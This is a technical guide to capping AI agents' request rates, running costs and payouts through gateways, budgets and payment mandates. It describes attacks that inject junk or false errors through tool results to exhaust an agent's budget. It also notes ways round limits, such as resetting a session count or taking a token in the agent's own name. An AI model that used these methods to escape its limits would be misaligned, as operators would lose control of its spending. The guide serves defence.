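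AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* sets up nested limits. In its example, a group of users shares 100 requests a minute, and no one in the group can make more than 20 a minute. These limits also apply to an agent's calls if the agent exchanges the user's token for one that still names the user. If the agent obtains a token in its own name, the user's limits don't apply, and the operator has to add a limit for the agent.

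A rate limit is easy to evade if it is counted by something the caller can change, such as a network address. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed security standard for agents' access to tools, requires at least a limit for each combination of credential and network address. With only that limit, a thief who used a stolen credential from forty addresses would get forty separate allowances. The standard also recommends broader limits, including one for each application, which would cap the thief's total across all addresses.

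The gateway should deduct a write from the buckets only after the write has passed every limit. Otherwise, a looping agent whose own bucket is empty could drain the shared bucket with calls that the gateway refuses, and block the other 39 copies. When a later limit refuses a call, AISIX gives back what the earlier limits deducted. AgentCore checks the most specific limits first and stops at the first refusal. It also checks rate limits before access permissions, so a call that the agent was never allowed to make can still use up its allowance.

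### Limiting writes in progress

A concurrency limit restricts how many calls can be in progress at once. The gateway gives each call a slot and frees it when the call finishes. This keeps calls from piling up on a slow system. It also limits how many writes are already on their way when someone stops the agent, which matters because the gateway may be unable to recall them.

A concurrency limit does not replace a rate limit. With c slots and writes that take d seconds each, an agent can make up to c/d writes a second. Two slots and half-second updates would allow four updates a second, or 14,400 an hour. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* notes, conversely, that a long session can hold a connection open while sending very few requests. Counting requests alone would not reveal how long the connection is held.

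Concurrent calls can also defeat a rate limit that counts writes only when they finish. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 total limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the others are checked. A rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The gateway should therefore count a write before forwarding it.

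### Sharing a count between gateways

Companies often run several copies, or replicas, of a gateway so that one can fail without stopping all traffic. If each replica keeps its own count, an agent limited to 200 updates an hour can make up to 800 through four replicas. Giving each replica a quarter of the limit keeps the total at 200, but an agent whose calls all reach the same replica gets only 50. The company also has to change each replica's share whenever it adds or removes one.

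The usual solution is to keep the counters in a fast shared database such as Redis. Each replica must check and update a counter in one atomic step, because otherwise two replicas could both read that one permit is left and both allow a write. Timestamps should come from the database's clock, because the replicas' clocks may differ.

Contacting the database for every write adds delay. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, can instead synchronise its counts periodically, but the shared total then lags behind the real one. Suppose four replicas synchronise every ten seconds and the agent has 20 writes left under its limit. In the worst case, each replica could allow 20 writes before the next synchronisation, for a total of 80. That may be acceptable for ticket updates, but the gateway should check the database before each refund.

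If the Redis database fails, AISIX goes back to separate counters on each replica, so the total limit grows with the number of replicas. It does not copy those counts back to Redis after the outage. API7 warns that AISIX uses separate counters by default, so an operator who adds a second replica without setting up Redis may unintentionally double every limit.

### What agents do when the gateway refuses

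A gateway usually refuses an excess call with the error code 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a Retry-After header giving the number of seconds to wait, but the agent can ignore it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services from three companies by serving them errors with a ten-second Retry-After. None waited as asked. OpenAI's retried a temporary server error early but did not retry a 429, Anthropic's retried neither, and xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests. These agents were only reading web pages, but operators cannot assume that agents writing to production systems will follow the header any better.

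The wording of an error can determine whether an agent retries. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on tasks in which one call failed because of a rate limit. The agents completed 6 per cent of the tasks when the message was "Wait before retrying." and 88 per cent when it named the call to repeat. With "Operation failed.", they completed 59 per cent, apparently because agents that had no reason to stop tried again.

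The agents had no clock and a repeated call succeeded immediately, so the experiment measured whether agents retried, not whether they waited. With a real limit, an agent that retried at once would get another 429. The program that runs the agent, not the model, should enforce the wait. The program can hold the call for the time given in Retry-After, then resend it without showing the model an error.

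Agents that hit a rate limit together and wait the same length of time will also retry together. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 simultaneous requests reaching a service that accepts 15 a minute. Most get a 429 ("too many requests") error, wait exactly two seconds and hit the limit again, and the cycle repeats. The remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, in which each program waits longer after every failure and adds a random amount to the wait. A run of 750 requests then completed without a dropped connection.

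Backoff works less well when independent programs share a limit. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) found that backoff still produced many 429 errors in this case. Two algorithms that responded to congestion reduced the errors by 70 to 97 per cent but increased total running time by 12 to 28 per cent. For the shop's forty support agents, a few extra minutes would matter little during a nightly clean-up but more while customers are waiting.

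### How a retry becomes a second write

When the gateway itself returns a 429, a retry is safe because the write never reached its target. *OpenPort Protocol* requires that a rate-limited request have no side effects. A retry after a timeout may not be safe, because the write may have gone through. If the support agent requests a $30 refund and gets no reply, the payment service may never have received the request, or it may have paid the refund and the reply was lost. A retry could pay the customer twice. For the same reason, the gateway should still count a timed-out write toward the limit.

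Checking before retrying does not always prevent duplicate writes. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in a simulated workplace with billing, tickets, email and other services. The test software introduced faults, then checked a hidden record of what had happened. When a write had succeeded but its reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5 per cent of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56 per cent of cases. The faults were deliberate, so these figures do not measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

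Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. Suppose the agent checks after a timeout and finds no refund. The request may be lost, and the agent must resend it to finish the task. But the request may only be slow, and until it arrives, every check gives the same result as if it were lost. An agent that always resends lost requests will therefore sometimes resend a slow one, and the customer will get two refunds.

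An idempotency key, an identifier sent with the write that stays the same on every retry, can prevent duplicate payments. The payment service stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the earlier result without paying a second time. In Li's tests, offering keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. When software outside the model attached the keys, 99 per cent of tasks succeeded without a duplicate.

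The software must reliably create the same key for a retry and a new key for a new write. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. With ten-minute blocks, a refund sent at 10:09:50 and its retry at 10:10:05 fall in different blocks and get different keys, so the customer could be paid twice. Two legitimate refunds of the same amount within one block could get the same key, so the second would never be paid. A key based on the business event, such as "first refund for order 4817, item 2", avoids both problems.

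MCP leaves this work to developers. In its July 2026 edition, a tool can pause to request missing information, and the agent's program then sends the original call again with the answer. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that this is a retry, and quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The operator therefore has to check that each write tool accepts an idempotency key and that the gateway passes it on. If a service accepts no keys and its delays have no known limit, a person should check whether a timed-out refund went through before anyone sends it again.

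### What current gateways offer

The rate limits in commercial gateways differ in ways that affect the support agent. The table compares AWS's AgentCore gateway, API7's AISIX and Databricks' Unity AI Gateway. The settings listed for Databricks come from Microsoft's Azure documentation.

| Feature | AgentCore | AISIX | Unity AI Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods for request limits | Second or minute | Second, minute, hour or day | Minute |
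| Keys include | Caller, role, target, tool and model | Caller's key, team, model and MCP server | Whole endpoint and user |

AgentCore can limit `update_ticket` to three calls a minute, but AWS's *Rate limit metrics* describes only a rate and a period, with no setting for the burst size b. Kamino (2026), in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, found that the limit behaved like a token bucket. With a limit of two calls a minute, 14 consecutive calls went through after an idle period. This was one informal test a week after release, but it suggests that an operator should measure the burst before relying on a low limit, because a burst of bad refunds is harder to correct than a few a minute.

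AISIX offers hourly limits and sliding windows, but it also has no setting for burst size. The shop could combine its limit of 200 updates an hour with a limit per minute. A limit of five a minute would allow at most 50 updates in any ten minutes, as the token bucket does, but would block a legitimate burst of 20. Raising the limit to 20 a minute would permit that burst but allow 200 updates in ten minutes. AISIX limits MCP traffic by server, so the shop would have to put ticket updates and refunds on separate servers to limit them separately.

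AgentCore also has temporal policies, rules that take an agent's earlier calls into account. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* refuses a fourth transfer within five minutes. Such a rule can also match a tool's arguments, so it could count updates to the same ticket. But it counts calls only within one session. AWS warns that the caller, who supplies the session's identifier, can reset the count by starting a new session.

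In AgentCore, a rate limit that names one caller does not apply to anyone else unless the operator adds a catch-all entry, so a configuration mistake can leave an agent without a limit. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, changes can take 30 seconds to take effect. The gateway also lets calls through if the rate-limit service is unavailable, and AWS advises customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. An operator who needs a firm limit on refunds should therefore set a second limit in the payment service, where it will still apply if the gateway's limit fails.

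## Capping what an agent's work costs to run

An agent can stay within its rate limits and still run up a large bill. Suppose the shop's support agent makes three model calls for each ticket update, at two cents each. At 120 updates an hour, its 360 calls cost $7.20. If a fault makes the agent attach a long product manual to every call, raising the price of each to 50 cents, the same 360 calls cost $180. A cap on running costs would limit this loss, but it would not limit the refunds the agent pays out.

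### What makes up the bill

Model suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Input tokens, which the model reads, usually cost less than output tokens, which it writes. PayPal's gateway stores separate prices for input, output, text read from a cache and text written to one, and it can apply different prices to very long prompts. It calculates the price of a call by multiplying each token count by its price and adding the results, as Sasidharan and colleagues describe.

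The cost of a task grows faster than its number of steps because the model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's program resends the whole conversation each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 110,000 input tokens over ten calls and 420,000 over twenty. At $5 per million tokens, the input cost rises from $0.55 to $2.10. Caching reduces the price of the repeated text but does not eliminate it.

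Agents also use paid tools and cloud servers. A web search may have a fixed price, which the gateway can look up in advance. A cloud server is harder to price because it keeps costing money after the tool call that started it has returned. An agent can start a $3-an-hour server with one call, finish its task and leave the server running all weekend.

### Why checking afterwards overshoots

The obvious way to enforce a cap is to keep a running total. The gateway checks that the total is below the cap before each call and adds the call's cost afterward. With a $10 cap and $9.99 already spent, a call that turns out to cost $4 passes the check and brings the total to $13.99. If several calls are in progress when the total reaches the cap, each can add its full cost. The total can therefore exceed the cap by up to the cost of the most expensive call multiplied by the number of calls in progress.

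In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested five common controls on an agent that kept retrying a failed step under a two-cent cap. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, limited the number of steps. A cost-tracking add-on and the LiteLLM proxy counted dollars, but only after each call. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs. A control that set money aside before each call never did. In a related test with a lower cap, the step limits allowed spending up to about 14 times the cap because they did not account for the cost of each step.

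The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's output. They show how each design behaves on one task, but not how often it would fail elsewhere. Khan also ran 160 sessions at several levels of randomness. In those sessions, the version that set money aside never exceeded its cap or wrongly refused a call.

### Reserve, dispatch, settle

To keep spending within the cap, the gateway sets aside the most a call could cost (reservation), sends the call (dispatch), and then replaces the reserved sum with the actual cost (settlement).

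The gateway can calculate the maximum because it has the full request, and the request can state how long the reply may be. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, count the tokens in everything the gateway will send, including system instructions, tool descriptions and earlier conversation. They add a small margin for counting errors and the maximum output length. In dollars, the reservation is:

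reservation = input price × (input tokens + margin) + output price × maximum output tokens

Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The support agent sends 20,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 4,000. Ignoring the margin, the gateway reserves $0.10 for the input and $0.10 for the output. The reply has only 400 tokens, so the call actually costs $0.11. If the agent has a $10 budget and has already spent $6, its account changes as follows:

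| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the call | $6.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| After reservation | $6.00 | $0.20 | $3.80 |
| After settlement | $6.11 | $0.00 | $3.89 |

The three sums always add up to the cap. As long as no call costs more than its reservation and the available sum never falls below zero, total spending cannot exceed the cap. In code, the gateway needs two operations:

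```
function reserve(budget, call):
    amount = maximum_cost(call)
    atomically:
        if budget.spent + budget.reserved + amount > budget.cap:
            return REFUSE
        budget.reserved = budget.reserved + amount
        save(call.id, amount, "reserved")
    return ALLOW

function settle(budget, call, actual):
    atomically:
        if call is already settled: return
        budget.reserved = budget.reserved - call.amount
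        budget.spent = budget.spent + actual
        save(call.id, actual, "settled")
```

The gateway has to save the reservation to durable storage before it sends the call. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, distinguishes reserving budget from only checking that enough remains. A check can reject a call that is too expensive, but it doesn't set money aside, so another call may spend the same money a moment later.

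A saved reservation also helps after a crash, because the restarted gateway can find any call that it reserved money for but never settled. The model supplier may or may not have charged for that call. Zhang's system releases the money only if it can establish that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. Chen and colleagues leave the reservation in place until the gateway establishes what happened. Both rules can tie up money that nobody spent, but releasing it after a fixed wait could let the agent spend the same money twice.

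Zhang's system treats a model call and its automatic retries as one logical call, and Zhang warns that its counts therefore match neither the number of requests sent nor the supplier's bill. If the shop wants a cap in dollars, the gateway should make a new reservation for each attempt that the supplier might charge for.

Sometimes the actual cost exceeds the reservation, perhaps because the gateway used an old price list. Chen and colleagues' gateway then blocks further calls and ends the run, since the guarantee no longer holds.

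The same procedure works for paid tools. For a search with a fixed price, the reservation equals the price. For the $3-an-hour server, the gateway could reserve $24 and enforce a shutdown after eight hours. If the agent stops the server after one hour, settlement returns $21. Without an enforced limit on running time, the server has no maximum cost, so the gateway cannot calculate a reservation.

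### Five sub-agents share ten dollars

Suppose an agent has $10 left in its budget and hands parts of its task to five sub-agents, each of which starts a $4 call at the same moment. With an ordinary counter, all five read a balance of $10 and proceed, spending $20 in total.

If the gateway instead checks the budget and reserves the money in one atomic step, one sub-agent reserves $4, leaving $6, and another reserves $4, leaving $2. The gateway refuses the other three. If one of the admitted calls ends up costing $1, the gateway returns $3 to the budget, raising it to $5, and one of the refused sub-agents can try again.

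The gateway needs the lock only while it checks and deducts. If it held the lock until the model replied, the sub-agents would have to work one at a time.

Another way to avoid the race is to divide the budget in advance. Each sub-agent would get $2 and could not spend another's share, but none could afford a $4 call. Dividing works well when the jobs are similar and each share covers at least one call, while a shared budget works better for uneven jobs.

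Khan reproduced the race with three simultaneous calls to a small Anthropic model. The table gives amounts in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23 units and had an estimated maximum of 31, except in the locked Rust version, which used a shorter prompt that cost 1.

| Version | Budget | Calls admitted | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Python counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
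| Python counter, locked | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust counter, locked | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget divided | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget divided | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unlocked version failed every time because three calls always cost 69. With a budget of 69 or more, the same code would have stayed within its limit, so a programmer could test it with a generous budget and never find the fault.

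Khan used the programming language Rust for some versions because its compiler can reject code that uses a value twice. Once the program has divided a budget, code that spends the original will not compile. This protects a programmer who forgets the lock, but it doesn't improve the cap. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates worked just as well. The protection works only inside one program, so a company with several gateway replicas still needs a shared database.

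A gateway offers a similar benefit without a special language. It keeps the counter itself, so the people who write the sub-agents cannot forget to lock it. The gateway's developers still have to implement the lock correctly, but only in one place.

### Sixty-three recorded overruns

Before the experiment, Khan surveyed overruns that users had reported. The survey covered open-source projects for building agents, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either a budget setting or a reported problem with runaway costs. Khan searched the projects' issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, 110 met the criteria for the catalog: 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, 28 gaps that maintainers had acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

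The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150 in unintended spending by one user. In another case, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got stuck in a loop while trying to shorten its conversation history, and one user spent $235 in four days. A single image encoded as text was enough to fill a model's context 31 times over.

Khan sorted all 110 entries, not only the confirmed overruns, by their main mechanism:

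| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---:|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are approximate. A second person sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately with the original sorting (0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Some incidents fit two groups, such as a retry loop that continued because the software ignored a setting meant to stop it. Agreement on the type of report, such as a bug or a feature request, was much higher, at 0.84.

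The catalog documents recurring overruns in 21 separately listed projects, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Khan chose the projects partly because they had such problems, and nobody knows how many agents ran without one. The catalog also omits private incidents and closed commercial products. Khan then examined 20 popular projects chosen without the cost-related keywords and found relevant reports in 12, which makes it less likely that the search terms created the pattern. However, one person judged all these reports, most of them from only the title and first comment, and the result does not give a rate per user or per task.

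Khan found no case in which a fix arrived before any user had paid for the fault. That is partly a result of the method, since people rarely file bug reports about caps that work. Late detection was a bigger problem than slow repair. Developers often fixed reported faults within a day or two, but users had already lost the money by the time they noticed the bill.

A cap would have limited the cost of most of these faults, though it would not have corrected any of them. The 22 entries about poor visibility are harder to deal with, because a gateway that receives incorrect cost figures will apply the cap to the wrong total.

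### The price of reserving too much

A reservation must cover the worst case, so it is usually too high. Khan's default method estimated tokens from the length of the text and doubled the result for Anthropic's models. The doubling was not excessive, since the unadjusted estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on complicated tool descriptions. Replies were also usually shorter than the maximum the reservation had to cover.

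Khan puts the resulting reservations at four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so the excess was much larger for some calls than for others. A company running 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents would spend $500 a day and reserve about $3,000. The company may have to deposit the extra $2,500 if its account is prepaid, but if it is billed afterwards, that amount exists only in the gateway's records.

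High reservations also cause the gateway to refuse work that the budget could have paid for. In a small trial with a real agent framework, Khan set a cap of five cents for 40 tasks. After 22 tasks were completed for 4.04 cents, the gateway refused the other 18 because the remaining budget, about a fifth of the total, could not cover another reservation. The unused share is smaller when the cap is large compared with one call. The support agent's $0.20 reservation can leave at most 2 per cent of a $10 budget unused, unless many calls run at once.

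More accurate estimates bring reservations closer to the actual cost. Khan's adaptive estimator, which adjusts to past calls, reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost without adding a delay. Counting the exact input with a tokenizer brought the median close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Lowering the output limit also reduces reservations without adding a delay. If the support agent's replies never exceed 1,000 tokens, lowering the limit from 4,000 to 1,000 reduces each reservation from $0.20 to $0.125. However, any reply that needs more than 1,000 tokens will be cut off.

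Models that reason before answering are harder to budget for. Suppliers charge for the reasoning even when they do not return it, and Khan estimates that it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply. According to Khan, the ordinary output limit does not cover reasoning, so a reservation based on that limit can be too low. In some tests, allowing for the reasoning led to reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Khan recommends using the supplier's limit on reasoning first and the gateway's budget as a second control. Operators should check how each model's supplier defines the output limit, then compare a sample of reservations with the bill.

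Settlement has a similar weakness because it relies on the supplier's usage reports. If a program cancels a reply midway, the final usage figure may never arrive. Khan simulated a supplier that reported only half the real usage. In that test, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, and the average overspend across all sessions was 14 per cent. When the supplier reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138 per cent. Correcting the total against the actual bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23 per cent. Few companies could get billing data that quickly, but even a daily comparison would reveal a persistent error.

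### Budgets based on normal runs

A daily cap for the whole agent limits the shop's loss, but one bad ticket could use it up and leave nothing for other customers. Chen and colleagues give each part of a task its own budget. Their system, Bounded Autonomy, starts from a fixed plan, and the agent decides how to do each part but cannot add new ones. A refund request might have four parts: find the order, check whether the customer qualifies, issue the refund and reply.

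Each part of the agent's work gets a single budget. The agent cannot renew it by retrying, restarting or changing its name, as it could with a per-session limit. The next part can begin only after the system confirms from the business's own records, rather than the agent's claim, that the current part is complete.

To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues recorded normal runs and calculated how much each part had needed. A budget equal to the total tokens used would stop a normal run, because every call must first reserve its maximum. Suppose a part makes three calls that use 2,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the last call has to reserve 8,000. The first two calls have already used 5,000 when the last one starts, so the part needs a budget of at least 13,000, even though it uses only 7,000.

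The system takes a high value from the normal runs and adjusts it upwards, using tasks that it left out of the first calculation. The budget is then:

budget = (1 + safety margin) × the larger of this value and the reservation for the first call

Chen and colleagues say the adjustment does not guarantee enough budget for any particular share of future tasks. They calibrated each combination of model and type of work separately, so an operator who changes the model should record normal runs again.

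They tested the system on simulated customer service and similar tasks, using a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. Without an attack, the defence made little difference. The Qwen agent completed 76 per cent of tasks with or without the defence and used 0.2 per cent more tokens with it. With the defence, the DeepSeek agent's success rate rose from 83 to 86 per cent and its token use fell by 1.4 per cent.

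The researchers then attacked the agents through tool results. In a context attack, they inserted up to four 128-kilobyte blocks of useless text, which the agent's program kept sending back to the model. In an output attack, one tool returned up to 512 kilobytes of repetitive text. In an error attack, up to four tool calls returned false timeout errors. The table gives the Qwen agent's average token use per task under the heaviest version of each attack.

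| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Change in tokens | Task success with defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 43%, against 57% without |
| Output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 48%, against 43% without |

The defence worked best against oversized output, where it cut token use by more than three quarters and the agent completed almost as many tasks. Under the heaviest context attack, it cut token use by less and the agent completed noticeably fewer tasks. An attacker who wants to disrupt the shop could make the agent use up its budget on nonsense, leaving real customers without a reply.

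The saving in the error attack was small because four false errors can cause only a short detour. Khan's retry loops had no such limit, and a fixed budget would save much more when an agent retries hundreds of times.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the budgets. Besides the budgets, the full system limited the size of tool results, shortened the conversation between parts and kept a small reserve for resuming interrupted work. The comparison agent had the same plan but none of these defences. An operator who copied only the budgets might not get the 76.9 per cent reduction, since a size limit alone would block much of a 512-kilobyte reply.

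### How PayPal adds a budget without starting from zero

Fixed plans suit repetitive work, but a large company also needs budgets for thousands of employees who use models in different ways. PayPal's gateway records spending separately for each person, model and period. A budget is a rule that adds up some of these records. Sasidharan and colleagues define how much of a budget a person has used as:

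ρ = (1/θ) × Σ c(u, m, ω)

c is what person u has spent on model m during the period ω, and θ is the limit. The sum covers every model the rule applies to. When ρ reaches 1, the gateway blocks that person's requests for those models, unless another rule overrides the limit.

Suppose an employee has spent $60 on model A, $30 on model B and $15 on model C this month. On the 20th, an administrator creates an $80 monthly limit for the most advanced models, which include A and B. The gateway divides the $90 already spent on A and B by $80 and gets 1.125, so it blocks the employee's next request for either model but still allows C.

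The new rule counts earlier spending because the gateway never stored that spending under a particular budget. If the gateway had kept a separate counter for each rule, the new counter would have started at zero on the 20th and allowed another $80. PayPal's method also lets administrators put a model in a new group without recalculating old records. Later price changes do not affect those records because they contain each call's dollar cost at the time.

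A new rule can block many people the moment it takes effect, so PayPal first runs new rules in shadow mode, where they only record what they would have blocked. A rule usually triggers an email to the employee at 90 per cent of the limit and blocks requests at 100 per cent. A rule can also pause a person's access for a fixed number of hours.

Allowing other models after a block helps an employee who can finish the work with a cheaper one, but a looping agent may just continue its loop on another model. The shop should therefore also limit the support agent's total spending across all models. PayPal's personal budgets do not cover applications that run without a user, but its workflow tokens can carry a signed budget that caps a workflow's total cost across all its users.

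PayPal's gateway calculates the cost of a request when the response ends, and the description of its budgets doesn't mention setting aside money before a call starts. Calls already in progress can therefore take a person over the limit. This is reasonable for monthly budgets, where one extra call makes little difference, but it would not work well for a $10 task with five sub-agents.

### Provider limits that stop requests, and alerts that do not

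Model suppliers also offer spending controls. Their advantage over the shop's gateway is that a faulty or stolen program can't avoid them while using the shop's account. But some only send an alert.

| Setting | What happens at the chosen amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | The customer gets a notification and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail with error 429 |
| Anthropic spend notification | The customer gets a notification |
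| Anthropic spend limit set by the customer | Requests fail with error 400 |
| Anthropic monthly cap for the account's tier | Requests fail with error 429 |

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly limit caps spending only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit", either for the whole organisation or for one project. Enforcement takes a little time, so spending can slightly exceed the limit. ChatGPT workspaces have separate limits, and OpenAI notes that a task already under way there may finish slightly over a user's limit.

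Anthropic lets customers set spending limits for the organisation and for individual workspaces, which are separate areas of an account. Anthropic's *Workspaces* also describes spend notifications, which alert customers when spending reaches chosen thresholds. The names are similar enough that an operator could set up a notification and mistake it for a cap.

A spending limit can also miss some usage. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a limit on the default workspace may neither count nor stop sessions of Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service. The organisation's limit does cover them. A shop running its support agent on that service should set the organisation's limit, even if it already has a workspace limit.

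These controls can also change. When OpenAI introduced project limits in May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted its settings page as saying that requests over the limit "will be rejected". A customer later wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that support staff had confirmed the limits only sent notifications. OpenAI's current documentation again describes a limit that stops requests. An operator can check whether a limit is enforced by setting a very low one on a test project and seeing whether requests over it fail.

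The agent's program has to recognise these failures. Error 429 usually means that a caller should wait and retry, but when an Anthropic account reaches its tier's monthly cap, access does not return until the next month unless the company raises the cap. The response has no Retry-After header, and automatic retries keep failing. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* likewise says that retrying will not restore access after an account reaches a spending limit. The program should read the more specific error code, stop the task and notify a person.

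A monthly limit is also too coarse to be the shop's only cap. Anthropic's lowest standard tier caps spending at $500 a month. In the earlier example of the attached manual, the support agent cost $180 an hour, so it would reach that cap in under three hours. Every other program on the account would then stop working too, possibly for weeks. A daily cap of $100 in the gateway would stop only the support agent, after about 33 minutes. The provider's limit would still apply if the gateway failed.

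## Capping the money an agent pays out

A cap on running costs leaves payouts unlimited, so purchases, refunds and transfers need dollar limits of their own.

### One refund, and a day of refunds

Suppose the shop caps each refund at $100 and total daily refunds at $1,500. Both caps are above normal levels, since refunds average $30 and total about $750 a day. The table shows what the shop would lose to three faults, assuming it pays no other refunds that day.

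| Fault | $100 per refund only | $1,500 a day only | Both caps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One refund of $1,400 instead of $14 | $0 | $1,400 | $0 |
| A loop that attempts 1,000 refunds of $30 | $30,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| A thief who attempts 1,000 refunds of $100 | $100,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

With only the daily cap, the mistaken $1,400 refund would also leave just $100 for everyone else, enough for three ordinary refunds.

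Even with both caps, a loop of small, valid refunds can cost the shop $1,500. At one $30 refund every two seconds, the loop reaches the daily cap in 100 seconds, probably before anyone reads an alert. A patient thief can take $22,500 in 30 days by staying within the $750 a day that normal business leaves unused. A daily total that resets at midnight has the same weakness as any fixed window, so the shop should use a rolling 24-hour total.

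With a limit of ten refunds in any hour, the loop could still pay out $300 almost at once, but it would need just over four hours to reach $1,500.

The shop can also limit what each payee receives. A limit of $100 a month per customer stops a loop that repeatedly refunds the same person $30 after the third refund, but it doesn't stop a loop that pays fifty people once each. Dakota, a payments company, warns that each new payee brings a new budget. It therefore requires a ceiling on the agent's total payments, by amount or number, before anyone can add a payee. The gateway should identify payees by the card or bank account that receives the money, because a name supplied by the agent may be wrong.

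An expiry time limits how long a permission lasts. If a manager approves a $300 refund as an exception, the approval can specify the order and expire after an hour, so a thief who finds it a week later cannot use it.

A refund should count toward every dollar limit when the gateway forwards it, just as the gateway reserves money before a model call. The gateway should subtract the refund from those totals only if the payment service confirms that it failed. A refund and any retries with the same idempotency key count once. Scheduled payments need to count too. Dakota charges them to the budget for the period in which they fall due.

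### Google's signed mandates

Some payment systems now enforce their own limits on agents, which helps if the operator's gateway fails. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is for agents that buy things on a person's behalf. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

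In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy or pay. A person who will be absent at the time of purchase approves an open mandate, which can limit the price, sellers, total budget and time allowed. The person approves it on a screen that no language model controls. The agent then finds a product and signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one seller and expires after an hour, and the agent closes it with a $199 purchase.

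AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checking among several companies. The credential provider compares the payment with the mandate before it releases the payment details the agent needs. The card network does the same if it takes part. The seller checks the items before completing the sale, and its payment processor checks that the payment details belong to that purchase. These checks must run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model for other steps.

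When a budget covers several purchases, the verifier must keep a running total. It adds each payment on approval, so pending payments already count. The specification has no rule for subtracting payments that later fail or purchases the seller refunds, so on a literal reading both still count. This is safer, because an agent could otherwise buy and return goods indefinitely without using up its budget.

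Under AP2, the agent should not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Since the agent may be faulty or hijacked, the credential provider should also keep its own record of used mandates. Units could cause errors too, because AP2 defines the maximum price in whole cents but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A verifier that read 10,000 cents as dollars would raise a $100 limit to $10,000.

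### Stripe's tokens and cards

The payments company Stripe offers a narrower permission called a shared payment token, which is in private preview. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the buyer's card details stay in the agent's Stripe account. The seller gets a token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time.

In a card payment, the card's issuer usually first approves and holds the amount (authorisation), and the seller then collects it (capture). According to Stripe's *Class GrantedToken.UsageLimits*, the token's maximum applies to the amount captured, and the seller cannot confirm a payment after the token expires. Stripe rejects payments made with an expired or exhausted token, according to *Shared payment tokens*, documentation from the billing company Lago.

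The agent can revoke a token at any time, which blocks new payments. Stripe does not say that revocation cancels a payment already authorised, so an operator who wants to stop that payment should cancel it separately. Refunds work as they do for any other card payment, and the token does not limit them.

The agent sets the maximum on Stripe's token, so if a language model can choose that number, the token restrains the seller but not the agent. The operator's gateway should hold the Stripe key and set the maximum instead.

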